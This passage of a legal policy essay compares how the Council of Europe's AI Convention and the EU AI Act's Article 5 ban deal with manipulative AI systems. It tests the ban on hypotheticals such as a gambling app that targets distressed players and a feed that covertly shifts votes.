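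|---|---|---|---|
| Citation of the Declaration | None | Two, neither about manipulation | None in the treaty, one in the explanatory report |
| Free opinion | Freedom of thought listed among the rights at stake | A concern in the chapter on risks | A duty in Article 5(2) |
| Hidden influence | Prohibition of deceptive experiments | Covert manipulation as a candidate for a ban | No express rule |
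| Micro-targeting | Companies may consult the authorities | A risk to elections when illegal | No express rule |
| Private companies | Due diligence on human rights | States should make companies respect rights | Each state chooses its approach |

Some of the Declaration's less controversial requests reappear in the treaty. Article 19 requires states to seek to ensure public discussion of important questions about AI, and Article 20 requires them to promote digital literacy. Neither article mentions the line between persuasion and manipulation, which the ministers had wanted the public to debate.

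States must also have rules on identifying AI-generated content and must seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. These duties would help someone who mistakes a chatbot for a person, but would do little for users of a slanted writing assistant, who already know that it is software.

### The dispute over general duties

The explanatory report defends the convention's broad wording. The principles are deliberately general, and each state may choose how to carry them out, because states have different legal systems and use AI in very different settings. Eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the United States, Japan, Israel and Uruguay, took part in the negotiations. A detailed rule on political messages would have had to suit all of them, though they protect free speech differently. General duties may also remain useful for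 longer than a ban written for the technology of 2024.

Defenders can add that the Convention is a framework for further agreements. In an early draft, the Council of Europe anticipated "binding or non-binding instruments" for specific sectors, and the final preamble still allows for further instruments on specific issues, so a protocol on manipulation could follow. In the meantime, states must report regularly on what they have done about both public authorities and companies.

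Civil society groups, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, objected to the convention's broad wording and to the freedom it gives states in deciding how to deal with private companies. The Supervisor, an EU watchdog, is a notable critic because its representatives were part of the EU's delegation during the negotiations.

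The critics' two objections differ in strength. The drafters seem right to have avoided an express rule against manipulation, since one would have been difficult to write without an agreed definition, and a vague rule could have endangered political speech. But this caution does not explain why they dropped even CAHAI's examples, which they could have listed as uses for states to examine.

The objection about companies is harder to answer. The feeds, adverts and writing assistants that researchers have tested are mostly of kinds that private companies run, and industry was a large part of the ministers' concern in 2019. The Declaration described a "growing onus on the industry" to act more fairly and openly, under the guidance of public institutions. A treaty that lets a state meet its duty through voluntary measures adds little to that. Some governments would probably have refused to join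 without this option, and a weak commitment from them may be better than none. But it is a serious drawback that the obligations are weaker for the companies most able to influence people at scale than for public authorities.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The Convention is not yet in force. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

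The treaty will enter into force a little over three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, and at least four more parties must ratify. No EU country has signed in its own name, so the three member states will probably have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine.

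The three parties that had made declarations by then took different approaches to companies. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors in full. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without specifying them. The EU declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU by implementing the AI Act, supplemented by other EU law where relevant. The Convention's effect on companies in the EU therefore depends mainly on the AI Act, which expressly prohibits some manipulative systems.

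## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems

The AI Act goes further than the Declaration and the AI Convention because it directly bans companies and public bodies from manipulating people with AI in certain ways. Article 5(1)(a) contains the main ban, and Article 5(1)(b) also prohibits exploiting vulnerable people. Both cover selling such a system as well as using one. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine for breaking them is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

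The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) came out two days after the prohibitions took effect. Versions in all the EU's official languages followed only on 29 July, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

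### What an authority has to prove

An AI system falls under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets five conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. The distortion works by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
4. People therefore take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
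5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act defines none of the three kinds of technique. Recital 29, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes subliminal stimuli as sounds, images or videos that people cannot perceive. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that follows media law, the Commission gives the example of text or pictures that flash up in a video too briefly for the conscious mind to register. Manipulative techniques are a broader category, which under the recital includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist. On this point the legislators sided with Klenk, who thinks manipulation can be open, against Susser and colleagues, who think it must be hidden.

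The word "purposefully" is awkward because a machine-learning system can discover a manipulative technique that nobody designed. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, concludes that the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This conclusion fits the second condition, which an effect alone can satisfy, better than the first.

The fourth condition looks like the hardest to prove, since it requires a comparison with something that did not happen. But an objective is enough under the second condition, so an authority could arguably rely on evidence of a company's aim, such as internal messages, without finding a particular person who decided differently. It would still have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. Recital 29 mentions important effects on physical health, psychological health and financial interests, but introduces them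 with "in particular", so other harms may count too.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. The system must also distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It need not use a special technique or impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The matching criterion in the Declaration is broader, covering any existing vulnerability and even cognitive biases, which everyone has. Being lonely or grieving does not by itself make someone vulnerable under Article 5(1)(b).

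The Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Like the AI Convention, it therefore does little to limit covert influence by a security service.

### How the wording changed

The Commission proposed a much narrower ban in April 2021. The table compares that proposal with the final text and with the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers against misleading and aggressive selling.

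| | Directive of 2005 | Commission's proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Any unfair commercial practice | Subliminal techniques | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques |
| What it distorts | Consumers' economic behaviour | A person's behaviour | The behaviour of a person or group |
| Purpose or result | Distortion, or likely distortion | Purpose only ("in order to") | Objective or effect |
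| Impaired ability to make an informed decision | Required | Not mentioned | Required |
| Harm | None beyond the distorted decision | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm |

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament's amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the ban. Most of the other changes also widened it. The proposal had covered only systems intended to distort people's behaviour, so a company could have argued that it only wanted more clicks. It had also covered only harm to people's health, which left out financial harm. The legislators also extended the ban on exploitation from groups defined by age or disability to individuals and to people in a difficult social or economic situation.

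But two changes narrow the ban. Harm must now be significant, and the authority must show that the system impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.

### Did the Declaration influence the ban?

The best evidence that the Declaration influenced the ban is in the Commission's impact assessment, the study of problems and possible remedies that accompanied the 2021 proposal. It cites the Declaration twice. The first citation is the only source for a claim that the "growing manipulative capabilities of algorithms" can leave people easily deceived or "hyper-nudged" into decisions against their own interests. The claim's wording is close to the Declaration's title. The second citation is in the justification for the ban, which the Commission describes as "consistent with" several Council of Europe recommendations. The Declaration comes first in the accompanying footnote.

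The first citation is a little troubling because the ministers had cited no studies for their claim about manipulation, which the Commission used as evidence two years later. Its other evidence was not much better. To show that toys and voice assistants can appeal to people's subliminal perception, the Commission relied on two magazine articles and a set of replies to a White House request for information.

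The second citation does not show that the ban was based on the Declaration, because it only uses the phrase "consistent with". The ministers had asked for research, debate and legal guarantees, but not for a ban. The Council of Europe's 2020 Recommendation, which the Commission cites in the same footnote, is a closer precedent because it asks states to prohibit deceptive and exploitative experiments.

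The Commission also left out much of what worried the ministers. It considered banning exploitative profiling and micro-targeting of voters and consumers but decided against it. Its reasons were that it had just proposed the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and that data protection and consumer law already dealt with much of the problem.

The Commission also had a personal connection to the Declaration through an official from DG CONNECT, its department for digital policy. According to the Council of Europe, she attended the expert committee's first meeting as an observer in March 2018. She returned that September, when the experts discussed the draft Declaration, and again in March 2019. Her unit dealt with e-commerce and platforms, however, so she may have been better placed to bring the committee's ideas into the Digital Services Act than into the AI Act.

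In October 2018 the Council of Europe recorded that Jan Kleijssen, its director for the information society, was its observer on the EU's high-level expert group on AI. Luciano Floridi and Karen Yeung were members of both expert groups. Yeung had coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017, so at least one idea in the impact assessment may have come directly from her work. In its ethics guidelines of April 2019, the EU group warned that AI can harness "sub-conscious processes" to manipulate people unfairly. Ideas could easily have passed from the Council of Europe to the EU. They could also have passed the other way, because the EU group started work in June 2018, while the Declaration was still a draft.

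The main evidence against the Declaration's influence on the ban comes from older EU law. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive defines materially distorting consumers' behaviour as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to take a decision they would not have taken otherwise. The second, third and fourth conditions of Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act follow this definition almost word for word. EU law has also banned subliminal techniques in television advertising since 1989, as has a Council of Europe treaty of the same year.

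The concern for vulnerable people also comes from an older law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The Commission's impact assessment describes people whose "mental infirmity, age or credulity" others might exploit, a list taken from the Directive. The Commission also suggested that the ban on manipulation could go into the Directive instead of a new law.

The Directive protects economic behaviour, while Article 5(1)(a) covers behaviour of every kind. This difference does fit the Declaration, in which the ministers warned in 2019 of control over "not only economic choices but also social and political behaviours". But anyone turning a consumer rule into a general rule on AI would probably have dropped the word "economic" even without the Declaration.

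The Commission's use of the Declaration to support its case for a ban is documented. The Declaration and the people associated with it plausibly helped make manipulation one of the practices the Commission chose to ban, but this is not proved. The claim that the ban's legal test comes from the Declaration is unsupported, and consumer law explains the test much better.

### A gambling app

Suppose a betting company's app infers from a player's speed of play, losses and late hours that he is upset, and offers him a free bet at that moment. The offer is not subliminal, because he can read it. But he does not know why it arrives then, and the timing works because he is less able to refuse when upset. If the designers chose distress as the trigger, the technique is purposefully manipulative. If the system learned only that offers at two in the morning bring in the most money, the authority would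 need the Future of Privacy Forum's reading, which does not require anyone to intend the manipulation, to treat the technique the same way.

The company would reply that the player knew the odds and might have bet anyway. Knowing the odds is a weak defence, because a person can have all the relevant information and still be too distressed to use it. Whether the player would have bet anyway is hard to establish in any single case, but companies that optimise offers usually test them on some customers and not on others. If players who received the timed offers deposited far more than similar players who received them at random times, the company's records would be good evidence that the timing changed decisions.

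Whether the harm is significant depends on the amounts lost. Losing €20 is not significant harm to a player, but debts or a worsening addiction would be. The authority would not have to wait for either, because the ban also covers harm that is reasonably likely.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities fits less well. Distress is not on its list of vulnerabilities, and it is debatable whether a gambling disorder counts as a disability. The ban would fit better if the app targeted people already in debt. Article 5(1)(a) probably covers an app that pushes distressed players into heavy losses. For smaller losses, consumer law would be easier to use, since it does not require significant harm.

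### A feed that shifts votes

Now suppose the owner of a social media platform wants one party to lose an election. For a month, the platform shows undecided users slightly more posts that make this party look bad. Every post is genuine, and nobody notices the change. Among five million users, 1% vote differently as a result.

The technique is hidden and deliberate, and voting counts as behaviour. It is less clear that the feed *appreciably* impairs anyone's ability to make an informed decision. In the experiment with re-ordered feeds on X, a week of changes shifted users' feelings about the other party by only about two degrees on a 100-degree scale. Proving that votes changed would also be difficult because ballots are secret. However, the authority could use the owner's instructions as evidence of the objective.

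The greatest difficulty in applying the ban to elections is that Article 5(1)(a) requires significant harm to a person or a group of persons. A voter who switches parties loses no money and does not fall ill. Fifty thousand such voters may change who governs the country, but this is harm to an election rather than to the voters themselves.

An authority could argue that the electorate is such a group, that the recital's list of harms is not exhaustive, and that the Act's stated aims include protecting democracy. The company could answer that the Act lists AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal if their developers meet requirements on matters such as risk management and human oversight. The company could argue that legislators would hardly have permitted systems whose purpose is to change votes if changing votes were in itself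 significant harm.

This answer is strong but not decisive, since a chatbot that openly campaigns for a party is high-risk even though it manipulates no one. A court could therefore treat covert interference that decided an election as significant harm. It is much less likely to find such harm in a feed that affects votes only as a side effect of maximising viewing time. Such a feed probably falls outside the high-risk category as well, because nobody intends it to influence an election. The Parliament wanted the Act to classify the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk, but the final text does not.

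The ban is therefore poorly suited to the Declaration's central concern, which was damage to the belief that people are independent moral agents. That damage is spread across a whole society, whereas the ban mainly suits cases with identifiable victims. Other EU laws deal more directly with elections. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to electoral processes, and a 2024 regulation requires labels on political adverts and restricts how advertisers target them. The 2024 regulation would not help much in the example, since the owner ranks ordinary posts and sells no adverts.

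### Too narrow or too vague?

Many critics who found the ban too narrow were writing about the draft. Cohen (2023) called "subliminal techniques" a highly ambiguous category and argued that it misses the source of manipulative AI's power, its growing ability to find and exploit weaknesses in how a particular person makes decisions. The final text partly meets this objection. It also covers manipulative techniques that are not subliminal, and Article 5(1)(b) now protects individuals as well as groups. But Article 5(1)(b) does not cover weaknesses such as impulsiveness or a need for approval, so people with these weaknesses must still rely on Article 5(1)(a).

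Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argued in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that the ban should cover preferences as well as behaviour, because each influences the other. The legislators did not add preferences. This may be the ban's largest gap relative to the Declaration. The ministers were worried about what people feel and think, while Article 5(1)(a) covers a changed opinion only if it leads to a decision and the decision leads to harm. A slanted writing assistant that shifts users' answers to a question about school tests by half a point would probably be legal, however many users it has, and so would an honest chatbot that argues better than a champion debater.

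The ban's harm threshold deliberately leaves some manipulation by AI legal. The European Commission's guidelines exclude from the ban manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm. The threshold is hardest to defend when many people each suffer a small harm. An app that tricks a million people out of €10 each takes €10 million but may not significantly harm any of them. The words "group of persons" may allow an authority to add up the losses, but the Act does not settle the question.

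Companies have reason to make the opposite complaint. A business that could be fined 7% of its turnover needs to know what "purposefully manipulative" means, but the Commission's guidelines offer only non-binding examples and case-by-case assessment. Many software features are borderline. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, considered nutrition labels clearly not manipulative but called YouTube's autoplay more controversial, because it exploits people's tendency to keep watching mindlessly.

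Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law, for example in advertising, do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The Commission likewise treats lawful persuasion as outside the ban, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that compliance with data protection law and the Digital Services Act can help a company show that it complies with Article 5. But the protection this gives companies is partly circular, because a practice must already be lawful to qualify for it.

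Scholars do not offer an easy line between acceptable influence and manipulation either. The marketing news site PPC Land reports on the doctoral research of Théo Antunes in *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. Antunes distinguishes five forms of influence by AI, of which only persuasion, which he describes as convincing someone through logical reasoning, has positive connotations. If authorities used logical reasoning as their test, a perfume advert and a charity appeal that shows one child's face would both fail.

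In practice, the threshold for harm protects such adverts better than any definition of manipulation does. An advertiser who cannot tell whether a campaign is manipulative can usually tell whether it is likely to ruin someone's health or finances. The two complaints therefore conflict, because lowering the threshold would catch more manipulation but would also expose more ordinary advertising and design to a vague rule. The threshold seems reasonable as long as the techniques remain undefined. Legislators who wanted to lower it would first have to define manipulation much more precisely, which the ministers left to public debate in 2019.
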